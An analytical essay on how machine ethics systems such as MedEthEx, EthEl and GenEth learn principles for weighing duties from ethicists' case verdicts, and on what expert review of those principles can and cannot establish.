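# How ethicists and domain experts have reviewed the principles that machine ethics systems learn from cases

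## What is reviewed and who reviews it

Machine ethics research tries to enable machines to take ethical considerations into account when they advise people or act among them. In one approach, ethicists judge a set of example dilemmas, and a program uses their verdicts to derive a learned principle, an explicit rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have developed this approach since the mid-2000s. Their systems include MedEthEx, which advises health workers, EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take medication, and GenEth, which ethicists can use to derive principles for other domains. One reason to have experts check a learned principle is that it may affect patients and others who had no part in making it. How much a check can establish depends on what the experts review and who they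 are.

### From a refused antibiotic to a piece of advice

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a competent adult patient who refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. The health professional can accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind, but she cannot force the treatment on him. The team concludes that she should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body, which outweighs the likely death.

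Before a program can use the story, case coding must turn it into features, duties and numbers. The three duties here are nonmaleficence (causing as little harm as possible), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Each action receives a number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. A −2 on nonmaleficence means that the action will probably cause severe harm that someone could have prevented. On autonomy, following the patient's wishes scores +2 if the professional believes that his decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not, while trying again scores −1. The duty differential is one action's number minus the other's, and it measures how much better or worse the first action does on that duty.

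| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Duty differential (accept minus try again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

Simple addition would give −5 and so favour trying again, contrary to the verdict. The team also rejected weighted sums, arguing that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate to one another. MedEthEx instead learned the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely. The program stores this principle as a set of clauses, each with a minimum for every duty differential. One action is preferable to another if its differentials reach all the minimums in at least one clause. The antibiotic case satisfies a clause whose only effective requirement is an autonomy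 differential of at least 3, so the program advises accepting the refusal. A professional using the system answers questions about her patient, and an interface built on ethicists' knowledge converts the answers into the numbers for each duty.

### Why conflicting duties need a rule

The idea of several duties that can outweigh one another comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) rejected the view that right acts are simply those that produce the most good. He argued that people have a number of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident, though the promise still carries some weight. Ross's list, which he did not claim was complete, contains fidelity to promises, reparation,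 gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence. He thought non-maleficence more stringent than beneficence.

Medical ethics has a shorter list. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, keep beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice and add respect for autonomy. MedEthEx uses all of these except justice, which its type of dilemma does not involve.

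Neither list settles what to do when duties conflict, and Ross did not think that anything could settle it in general. When an act is right in one respect and wrong in another, he wrote, there is "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" about the act as a whole. He compared the task to judging a poem that is beautiful in some qualities and not in others. The four principles have the same limit. The BMJ article *Medical ethics* concedes that they "do not provide ordered rules". Anderson and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, because a person who may rely on intuition can rationalise nearly anything by declaring the convenient duty the strongest. Their remedy is the learned principle. Ross thought no such principle was available, but they claim success only for a narrow domain in which ethicists already agree.

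Bioethicists make vague principles more usable through specification, which Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, defines as making a general norm less indeterminate, so that it guides action better, while keeping its moral commitments. When principles conflict, bioethicists balance them by determining their relative weight. A learned principle does some of both for one type of dilemma. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) objects to the four-principles approach on the grounds that nobody can specify or balance principles without a theory of what is good and bad for human beings. The same objection applies to learned principles, because anyone who assigns a value of −2 to beneficence is already relying on such a theory, even if they don't state it.

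### How the principle is learned

The Andersons take their general method, reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. A person using it moves back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, adjusting them until they fit. In the Andersons' version, the team finds or invents dilemmas in which duties conflict and ethicists agree on the answer. A program generalises from those answers, and the team then tests the result on further cases and revises it where it departs from what ethicists think right.

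Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which they cite, sets stricter conditions on the judgements that may serve as evidence. A competent judge needs normal intelligence, knowledge of the facts, an open mind and an imaginative grasp of the interests at stake, but no professional qualification. The judgement must concern an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judge must have nothing to gain or lose by it, and everyone concerned must have had a fair opportunity to state their side. Other competent judges must decide similar cases in the same way. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying the principle under test, because that would make the test circular. The Andersons meet the condition on agreement by choosing cases on which they believe ethicists agree. Dilemmas that the team invents would not qualify, because they are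 hypothetical.

Rawls also allows principles and verdicts to correct each other. A principle gains support when it conflicts with a verdict of competent judges and they decide, on reflection, that the verdict was wrong. In their account of testing and refinement, Anderson and colleagues mainly describe ethicists' intuitions correcting the principle, rather than the reverse.

The system generalises from cases using inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples marked as true or false. Each example here is an ordered pair of actions, marked true if the first is ethically preferable to the second. In the antibiotic dilemma, "accept" is preferable to "try again", so the pair (accept, try again) is a true, or positive, example, with differentials of −4, −4 and +3. Swapping the two actions produces a false, or negative, example, with differentials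 of +4, +4 and −3. The ethicist does not have to judge the negative example separately, because it follows from her verdict on the positive one.

Anderson and Anderson's later system, GenEth (2014), starts with a rule so general that it holds for every pair of actions, in either order. It then raises the minimum differentials until the rule covers no negative case. If the rule stops covering a positive case, the program adds another clause to recover it. A rule is complete if it covers all the positive cases and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones.

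ILP guarantees that a learned principle is complete and consistent only in relation to the training cases, the judged dilemmas from which the program learned it. The 2006 article also uses both words in a broader sense, for the qualities of a good ethical theory. In that sense, a complete theory gives an answer in any dilemma, and a consistent one never makes the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances.

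A rule that GenEth learns can fit its training cases and still give no guidance on a new one. If GenEth's procedure ran on the antibiotic case alone, the search could stop at a single requirement, an autonomy differential of at least −2. The positive case meets it with +3 and the negative case fails it with −3, so the rule is complete and consistent. But if a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, the autonomy differential is +2 for accepting it and −2 for trying again. Both actions meet the requirement, so the rule does not help the professional choose between them, however much harm is at stake. Further training cases close such gaps one at a time. Anderson and Anderson therefore call a principle's determinations about untested cases "provisional". Researchers can test these determinations on held-out cases, which are dilemmas they did not use in learning, but someone has to judge those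 dilemmas too.

### What an expert can check

The system's verdict on a case is the easiest thing for an expert to review. She reads the case description and chooses an action, and if the system chose the same one, there is verdict agreement. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compares choices in this way. The reviewer does not need to know logic or see the principle, but her answer reveals little about the principle because many different rules lead to the same choice. For example, a rule that forbade health workers ever to question a refusal would also have them accept the antibiotic patient's decision.

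She can also check the case coding by comparing the description with the numbers. Suppose she suspects that relatives pressed the patient into refusing. Under the definition that Anderson and colleagues use, outside pressure can make a decision less than fully autonomous, so accepting it would score +1 on autonomy instead of +2. That one-point change lowers the autonomy differential from 3 to 2, and the same learned principle then yields the advice to try again. A reviewer might also question why the patient's expected death lowers the score for accepting on two duties, and why trying again receives full credit for preventing that death when a man with long-standing convictions may well refuse a second time. Ross assumed that good comes in definite amounts but doubted that anyone could measure it exactly.

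A reviewer can also inspect the wording of the principle itself, and accepting it is called rule endorsement. Rawls required that principles be expressible in ordinary language and understandable to an average competent person, and an English sentence fits that requirement. But "severe" and "fully autonomous" are open to interpretation, so two ethicists may endorse the same sentence and then apply it differently at the bedside.

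The program applies the formal rule behind the English sentence, with its clauses and minimums. A reviewer who reads that rule can find commitments that the English version does not show. Anderson and colleagues describe part of the space that their rule covers as "somewhat speculative", because the program treats combinations of differentials near a positive case as positive too until a negative case turns up among them. A reviewer who endorses the English sentence has not necessarily approved each of those combinations. Checking them takes some comfort with logic, or help from a colleague who has it.

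According to Anderson and Anderson, ethicists who disagree about a dilemma may see different ethically relevant features in it, see the same features to different degrees, or give them different weights. The first two disagreements are about how the case is coded, and the third is about the principle. If a reviewer only marks a verdict as wrong, the system's builders have to guess which kind of disagreement she has.

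### Who does the checking

The first reviewer is usually the project ethicist, a member of the team that built the system, who often also supplies the verdicts. The MedEthEx team took its verdicts from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views it said reflect a general consensus. A project ethicist understands the coding and can quickly spot a misreading, but her later agreement with the principle is weak evidence for it. She helped to supply the judgements behind it, and once she knows the principle she may apply it without noticing, which is the circularity Rawls warned against.

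An ethicist who did not help build the system offers a more independent opinion, particularly if she judges the cases before she sees the principle. She may still share the team's assumptions, since ethicists in one field tend to read the same textbooks. Buchanan and Brock were outside the MedEthEx team, but they supplied verdicts through a published book and did not review the system.

Clinicians can say how likely the infection is to kill and whether the patient has understood his situation. The MedEthEx team chose medicine partly because health workers would have the information needed to judge how strongly each duty applies. Clinicians are therefore good reviewers of how cases are coded, but they have no special authority on how to weigh autonomy against harm.

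A professional board rules collectively, often with official standing. In an *Indiana Law Journal* article, Beauchamp lists balancing, specification, a procedure and a form of authority among the ways to resolve a conflict between principles. A board can supply the last two. Its approval may settle what practitioners should do in the meantime, even if individual members would have decided otherwise.

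The remaining group is the people affected, here the patients. In the procedure that the MedEthEx team describes, ethicists supply the verdicts and use their intuitions to test the result, while the patient appears only as a character in the case. Rawls would have wanted to hear the patient's side before anyone reached a judgement. The antibiotic patient might say that taking the drug would itself gravely harm him, but the coding cannot record that harm because it scores his beliefs only under autonomy.

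## MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons and Chris Armen, a computer scientist, built MedEthEx in 2005 and 2006, after working on a simpler program called Jeremy. Jeremy applied a version of utilitarianism in which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each affected person would feel and how likely that was, and the program multiplied the two and added up the results. The team thought this theory was consistent and practical, but it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists find unacceptable. The team therefore moved to a theory with several duties. They still required any theory to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists, among other standards.

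### The dilemma and its 18 cases

MedEthEx handles only dilemmas like the antibiotic case, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health professional has recommended. His refusal is fully autonomous if he understands his medical situation and what is likely to happen without the treatment, and if he is sufficiently free of both external and internal constraints. External constraints include pressure from other people and a lack of money. Internal constraints include pain, the effects of medication, and irrational fears that will probably pass.

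In this dilemma, nonmaleficence concerns preventable harm to the patient, and beneficence concerns improvements in his quality of life. Both duties use the full scale from −2 to +2, but the team left out −2 for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* that they would never force a patient to take a treatment, and that trying again to change his mind violates his autonomy only minimally. The team also left out 0, because the dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy.

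The team counts 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2). Accepting the refusal may lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. The patient may also lose no benefit, some benefit or a great deal of benefit, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous. The count assumes that the two actions have opposite scores on harm and benefit, so if accepting scores −1 on a duty, trying again scores +1.

### The four training cases

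The antibiotic patient described earlier is the first training case. In the second, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a medication that could only relieve some of his symptoms. He has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous because it rests on false information, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it.

In the third case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him. In the fourth case, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor believes that he is refusing because he is depressed and that the operation could transform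 his life, so she should also try again.

| Training case | Nonmaleficence (accept / try again) | Beneficence (accept / try again) | Autonomy (accept / try again) | Verdict | Duty differentials (better action minus worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 | +2 / −1 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Virus | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Cancer | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
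| 4. Facial growth | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The team could not use a weighted sum because no fixed weights fit both the first and third cases. In the cancer case, 2 points of harm and 2 of benefit together outweigh 2 points of autonomy. With fixed weights, 4 points of harm and 4 of benefit would then outweigh 4 points of autonomy, and so would also outweigh 3. But in the antibiotic case they do not outweigh 3. The team's objection to linear weights is therefore sound for the numbers they chose, but it depends on accepting a fully autonomous refusal scoring only one point more than accepting a defective one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the learned principle's answers in all 18 cases.

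### The clauses and the English principle

MedEthEx learned four clauses from these four verdicts and their reversed versions. An action has to meet the minimums of only one clause. A minimum of −4 has no effect because no differential can be lower, so the table shows it as "none".

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Training case behind it | Further cases it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
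| 1 | none | none | 3 | Antibiotic | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Virus | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | none | −2 | Cancer | 5 |
| 4 | none | 3 | −2 | Facial growth | 0 |

Clauses 1, 3 and 4 match parts of the English principle. Under clause 1, the professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal. Under clauses 3 and 4, the professional should challenge any other refusal that involves any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence, respectively. Clause 2, which matches no phrase in the English principle, covers refusals that are not fully autonomous but that the professional should still accept because little is at stake.

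Suppose a patient believes a false rumour and refuses an injection that would prevent a moderately painful infection but would not otherwise improve his life. Accepting his refusal scores −1 on nonmaleficence, 0 on beneficence and +1 on autonomy. Trying again to change his mind scores +1, 0 and −1. The program first tests whether trying again is preferable, which gives differentials of +2, 0 and −2. Clauses 1 and 2 fail because the autonomy differential is too low. Clause 3 requires at least +1 on nonmaleficence and at least −2 on autonomy. The case meets both requirements, so trying again is preferable.

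The program must also check the opposite order, with differentials of −2, 0 and +2. Clause 1 fails because the autonomy differential is only 2. Clauses 2 and 3 fail on nonmaleficence, and clause 4 fails on beneficence. Accepting is therefore not preferable to trying again, so the program gives a single answer and advises the professional to try again.

Applied to all 18 cases, the clauses yield "accept" 11 times and "try again" 7 times. Nine of the 11 acceptances are the fully autonomous refusals. The other nine cases look like this:

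| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial growth) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (cancer) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

### How much the program had to learn

Anderson and colleagues argue that their method is supported by the fact that four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering the other 14. This perfect score on held-out cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 14 verdicts follow from the training verdicts by an inference that the team itself calls common sense. The inference is that if one action is preferable to another, it remains preferable in any case where it does at least as well on every duty differential.

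The antibiotic patient's refusal is fully autonomous and will probably lead to death. If a professional should accept it, she should also accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to less harm, which determines the answer in the eight other cases with fully autonomous refusals. The virus verdict determines the answer in the case where nothing is at stake, and the cancer verdict does so in the three cases with the same or greater harm and the same or greater loss of benefit. This inference therefore determines the answer in 12 of the 14 held-out cases without any learning beyond the four verdicts.

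In the other two cases, including the injection example, the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some or severe harm, but the patient would lose no benefit. None of the training cases involves harm without any loss of benefit, so the program had to generalise. Clause 3 could have required some loss of benefit and still fitted all four verdicts. The program left beneficence unrestricted because the clause excluded the negative cases without that requirement. The team acknowledges that its implementation is biased towards restricting as few duty differentials as possible.

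The English principle therefore goes further than the training verdicts when it refers to "any" violation of nonmaleficence. The verdicts support trying again when some harm comes with some loss of benefit, but they do not show that some harm alone is enough. An ethicist who wanted to test what the program had added would learn the most by judging these two cases.

### Does the principle support Ross?

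Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The principle does agree with Ross, since it justifies trying again after a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the patient would otherwise suffer some harm, but not if the patient would only lose some benefit.

However, the four verdicts do not require this ranking. A rule could instead give harm and lost benefit equal weight, with one point for some harm, two for severe harm, and the same scale for lost benefit. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the professional tries again when the total reaches two. The total is one in the virus case, so she accepts, and two in the cancer and facial growth cases, so she tries again. Because this rule also accepts every fully autonomous refusal, it fits all four training cases as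 well as the learned principle does.

The equal-weight rule and the learned principle differ in only one of the 18 cases, the one with some harm and no lost benefit. Harm has greater weight in the learned principle because of MedEthEx's answer to this case, which came from the way the program generalises. If the ethicists had been asked about the case and had favoured trying again, there would have been a firmer basis for ranking harm above lost benefit, but the rule would have been restating their own judgement.

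The ethicists were unlikely to be neutral on the question anyway. The team took its theory from Ross and, before describing any training, explains in the same article that nonmaleficence is the stronger duty. When people who accept a ranking supply the verdicts, a principle that reproduces the ranking shows that the program captured their views. The principle would be better evidence for Ross if the verdicts came from ethicists who did not already agree with him and included cases in which harm occurs without any loss of benefit.

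### Who vouched for the verdicts

The team relied on its project ethicist and on Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989). The book is about surrogate decision making, in which one person decides for another who cannot, whereas every patient in MedEthEx is a competent adult. The team extrapolated its verdicts from the book's discussion of similar types of cases. Buchanan and Brock did not judge the 18 combinations of numbers that MedEthEx uses.

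The Andersons acknowledged in 2007 that they had assumed a consensus among bioethicists on the correct answers. They thought that biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields do, partly because they have discussed so many actual cases and share the goal of the patient's health. Those reasons make agreement plausible for the field as a whole, but they do not establish it for a particular patient who refuses a particular treatment.

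In the same year, the Andersons wrote that a consensus of ethicists had verified the principle's answers in the 14 held-out cases. However, they named no group of ethicists who had judged those cases, and they described a formal comparison with ethicists' decisions as future work. The consensus therefore seems to have been assumed. They also wrote that the answers outside the training set were consistent with Buchanan and Brock's judgements. They fairly called this preliminary support, since Buchanan and Brock's book had helped to supply the training verdicts.

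Neither of the two 2006 papers on MedEthEx reports using a panel of outside ethicists or clinicians. Years later, Anderson and Anderson used an Ethical Turing Test with five outside ethicists to check the principles they had developed with GenEth. The dilemma of a patient who refuses treatment was the most contested in that test, which counts against the assumption that MedEthEx's answers were uncontroversial.

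A panel in 2006 could have raised several questions about the training cases. One concerns the virus patient, who refuses his medication because of a false rumour. Full autonomy requires sufficient understanding, so a doctor who corrects the rumour may be helping him decide more autonomously. But the coding gives trying again to change his mind −1 on autonomy, as it does in every case. A clinician might reply that she would routinely correct the rumour before considering whether to accept the refusal.

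Clinicians might also have asked whether the cancer and facial growth patients belong in this dilemma. The cancer patient denies clear evidence of his illness, and the other patient's doctor attributes his refusal to depression. Either condition could lead a doctor to assess whether the patient is competent to decide, but the dilemma assumes that he is. If he is not, the doctor's choice is no longer between accepting his refusal and trying again to change his mind.

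The questions that turn a patient's situation into numbers also needed checking. In MedEthEx's interface, each duty has its own series of questions, and the user's answers lead to a score or to a request for more information. Anderson and colleagues do not report testing whether two professionals would give the same patient the same scores. Since a single point on autonomy can reverse the advice, differences in how users answer could matter as much as differences in the principle applied.

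The team wrote that once ethics experts were comfortable with the results, designers could in principle build an ethical component into machines that act in the same domain. They did not specify how many experts would have to be comfortable, or whether they should examine the verdicts, the English principle or the clauses.

### One English sentence, two formal rules

The same team gave a second account of the system in a conference paper. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents an advisor that learns from cases in one type of dilemma and then gives guidance in similar and new cases. The conference version uses five training cases instead of the journal version's four, and its clauses are different. The English principle and the answers in all 18 cases are the same, so an ethicist who compared the two versions by reading the English sentence or checking the 18 verdicts would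 find no difference.

The two versions' clauses can give different results for other combinations of numbers. Suppose that two actions are equal on nonmaleficence and autonomy, but the first is one point better on beneficence, so the differentials are 0, 1 and 0. Most people would choose the first action, because it does more good and is otherwise no worse. The journal version's clauses make each action preferable to the other, while the conference version's clauses make neither action preferable.

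Clause 2 of the journal version causes the contradiction. All three of its minimums are below zero, so an action can meet them even if it is slightly worse than the alternative on every duty. The first action meets them with differentials of 0, 1 and 0, and the second with 0, −1 and 0. Two actions with identical scores produce the same contradiction, since each meets the minimums with differentials of 0, 0 and 0.

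Raising clause 2's minimum for autonomy from −1 to 2 would remove this contradiction. The rule would still give the same answers in all 18 cases, and the English principle would still describe them. But in the example where one action is better on beneficence, neither action would be preferable under the rule. So an ethicist's approval of the English principle cannot show which minimum the program should use.

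The journal article describes a space of 729 points, one for each combination of three differentials between −4 and +4. Applying the rule's four clauses in both directions at every point shows how often the rule contradicts itself. This count is calculated from the published clauses, and the team does not report it.

| Autonomy differential | Points at which each action is preferable to the other |
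|---|---|
| −4 or −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 23 |
| −1 | 35 |
| 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 |
| Total | 151 |

Clause 2 alone accounts for 63 of the 151 points. At the other 88, one clause favours the first action and a different clause favours the second. Under the rule, at least one action is preferable at each of the 729 points. Each comparison between two different sets of scores appears twice, once in each order, so the 151 points represent 75 of the 364 such comparisons, plus the point at which the actions tie on every score.

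None of these points is among the 18 cases, so the contradictions do not affect any advice MedEthEx gives about the dilemma as the team coded it. The team also expected to revise the clauses as new cases arrived, and proposed to test the space by checking whether any negative case fell inside it. At the 151 points, the rule would fail that test whatever an ethicist decided. Whichever action she chose, the pair that listed the other action first would be a negative case that the rule wrongly covers.

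Some of the contradictions are close to ordinary cases. For the cancer patient, accepting the refusal scores −1 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +1. A clinician who has already talked to him at length may think that another conversation is unlikely to prevent any harm. She could reasonably change the +1 to 0, which is the team's score for an action that is not likely to cause or prevent harm. If she leaves the other scores alone, the principle contradicts itself, because the differentials for accepting (−1, −2 and +2) satisfy clause 2 and the differentials for trying again (+1, +2 and −2) satisfy clause 3.

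The published decision procedure looks for an action that supersedes all the alternatives, but here each action supersedes the other. The clinician has only declined to assume that the second attempt would work, without questioning the English principle or the verdict that she should try again. The coding behind the 18 cases excludes her answer, but a version of the program that let users score each action separately would have to handle it. So would any system that applied the same clauses to another dilemma, as the Andersons later did for medication reminders.

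## EthEl and the eldercare robot's medication reminders

Anderson and Anderson (2008) presented EthEl in *ETHEL*, at a symposium on artificial intelligence in eldercare. The system reminds an elderly patient to take medication and, if the patient disregards the reminders, decides whether to notify an overseer. EthEl acts on the learned principle itself, whereas MedEthEx advises a health professional, who can ignore the advice. Because no professional reviews each decision before EthEl acts, a fault in the principle or the coding can affect the patient directly.

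### Borrowing the treatment-refusal principle

The Andersons first gave EthEl the principle that MedEthEx had learned because they considered the two dilemmas analogous. Both involve nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they compare notifying the overseer to trying again to change the patient's mind, and leaving the patient alone to accepting his refusal.

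The analogy has two weak points. A MedEthEx patient has heard a recommendation and rejected it, but someone who misses a noon pill may have forgotten, in which case there is no decision to respect or challenge. Notifying also differs from trying again because it tells a third person what the patient has done. The team's later scores reflect this difference, with notifying at −2 on autonomy in Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), compared with −1 for trying again in MedEthEx.

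### What the doctor enters

According to the Andersons' 2010 *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good*, the overseer enters five facts about each medication: the time to take it, the most harm that could result from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medication could do, and how long it would take for that good to be lost. The options for harm include none, some and considerable.

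The program uses these facts to change the scores over time. While the patient goes without the medication, the nonmaleficence and beneficence scores rise for reminding and fall for not reminding. EthEl issues a reminder once reminding is preferable under the principle. If the patient disregards it, the program compares notifying with not notifying in the same way.

The doctor's estimates therefore determine how long the robot waits. Suppose the scores change evenly, the program allows fractions, and the patient's choice is not fully autonomous. If missing a pill would cause considerable harm after eight hours, the differential on nonmaleficence rises from 0 to 4 over that time and reaches the MedEthEx principle's minimum of 1 after two hours. If the doctor enters "some" harm instead, the differential rises only to 2, and the robot waits four hours. For a pill that prevents no harm but offers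 a great benefit, the minimum differential is 3, which takes six hours to reach.

A pill that offers only some benefit would never trigger a reminder, because its differential never rises above 2. The same numbers describe a MedEthEx case in which a patient with a virus refuses medication for his symptoms and the doctor accepts his decision. A nurse who reviewed the reminder case could have pointed out that someone who forgot a similar pill, unlike that patient, hasn't chosen to refuse it and would probably welcome a reminder.

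### Edith's missed pill

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of the system, retells a numerical example from *ETHEL* with a patient called Edith. She is an hour late taking her pill but can still wait without harm. Reminding her scores 0 on nonmaleficence, 0 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, while not reminding her scores 0, 0 and +2. As the danger grows, the scores for reminding her become 1, 1 and −1, then 2, 2 and −1.

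The critique does not give the later scores for not reminding, so the table below fills them in. These scores fall as the scores for reminding rise, as the Andersons describe.

| Time | Remind | Do not remind | Duty differentials (remind minus do not remind) | Totals (remind / do not remind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +2 | 0, 0, −3 | −1 / +2 |
| Later | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +2 | +2, +2, −3 | +1 / 0 |
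| Latest | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | +4, +4, −3 | +3 / −2 |

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adds up each action's scores and picks the higher total, so the robot starts to remind Edith at the second stage. But the Andersons do not add scores, and with these numbers the MedEthEx clauses never favour a reminder. Not reminding scores 3 points higher on autonomy at every stage, which satisfies one clause regardless of the harm. At the last stage, the differentials match those of MedEthEx's first training case, in which the professional accepts the refusal of a patient who will probably die without an antibiotic.

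The principle works as intended if not reminding scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The differentials at the second stage are then +2, +2 and −2, as for the MedEthEx patient who denies that he has cancer, so the robot reminds Edith. But +1 means that her choice is not fully autonomous, which is a sensible assumption if she forgot the pill but questionable if she understands the consequences and does not want it. The robot needs to tell these situations apart, and it cannot do so from the doctor's five entries, which describe the medication and not her reasons.

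### How the principle lost a condition

Under the principle in Scientific American, a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not challenging it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The principle that MedEthEx learned applied only to refusals that were not fully autonomous. The newer principle drops that condition, even though the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult.

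Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a formal rule that matches the newer statement. GenEth produced it with the help of an ethicist. Its clauses set the following minimums for notifying:

| Clause | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3 | none |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

In their example, notifying scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 on harm and +1 on autonomy. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives differentials of +2 on harm and −2 on autonomy. Clause 1 requires a harm differential of at least +1, so the robot notifies the overseer.

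Scores for autonomy now run from −1 to +1, so the coding has no number for a fully autonomous refusal. If notifying and not notifying have opposite scores, there are six possible cases, since the patient may or may not be harmed and may lose no benefit, some benefit or a great deal. The robot notifies the overseer in the three cases with harm and in the one with no harm but a great loss of benefit. MedEthEx gives the same answers when a refusal is not fully autonomous, so the reminder system in effect applies that half of the original principle to every patient.

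A milder version of the antibiotic case, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, shows the difference. The patient again refuses the drug on religious grounds and understands the consequences, but the complications it would probably prevent are unlikely to be severe. The Andersons write that medical ethicists would accept his decision, and MedEthEx's principle leads to the same conclusion. Under the reminder rule, the harm alone is enough for the robot to report him.

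One reasonable defence of the change is that a notification does not force the patient to take anything, and the nurse or doctor who receives it can talk to him and still accept his refusal. A robot that cannot judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous may be right to pass the question to someone who can. But this is an argument for a new principle about when to involve other people, and verdicts about how persistent a doctor should be do not establish that principle. An ethicist would notice the missing condition by reading the two English principles side by side, but not by judging only cases of forgetful patients.

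### The clinician's part

The Andersons' system has an overseer, typically a physician according to Scientific American, who enters the facts about the medication and receives an e-mail when the robot gives up on reminders. The rule depends heavily on estimates of how soon a missed dose becomes dangerous, which doctors are well placed to make.

Ethicists supplied the verdicts behind the principle, and the Andersons' accounts of EthEl between 2007 and 2010 report no clinical review of it. They do not describe doctors or nurses judging the reminder cases, reading the clauses or deciding whether the robot had sent a notification at the right time. They also do not report a real physician entering values for a real patient. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* mentions a team of doctors, lawyers and programmers, but only as part of an imagined story.

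A doctor could use EthEl every day without endorsing its principle. When she enters "considerable harm" and "four hours", she is making a medical prediction, not judging that this much harm justifies overriding the patient's wishes. She may not know that the program will draw that conclusion. If she received too many notifications, she could reduce them by entering less harm or a longer delay, but this would put a false medical estimate in the record and leave the principle unchanged.

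### Six actions and seven duties

The Andersons programmed their principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. The version they described in 2010 could find a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer. They later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute on a version with a wider range of behaviour, which can charge its battery, remind or engage with the patient, warn a patient who does not comply, notify the overseer or look for a task.

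Anderson and colleagues list ten perceptions that determine the scores, including a low battery, the time for a reminder, a refused medication, an ignored warning and a patient who has not moved for a long time. They also list seven duties for the robot: to honour commitments, stay ready for use, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The table gives the scores at one moment and leaves out harm, non-interaction and immobility, on which all six actions score 0.

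| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Readiness | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The robot uses the learned principle to compare actions in pairs, ranks all six by preference and carries out the top one, which here is the reminder. It repeats this decision about ten times a second. If several actions tie for first, the robot may choose any of them.

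Reminding scores 2 points higher on commitments than engaging does and the same on every other duty, so choosing between them doesn't require ranking the duties. Compared with charging, reminding gains 2 points on commitments and loses 2 on readiness. Compared with seeking a task, it gains 2 on commitments and loses 2 on good to the patient. Choosing to remind therefore depends on the robot's commitment to give the reminder outweighing both its readiness and the good it might do elsewhere.

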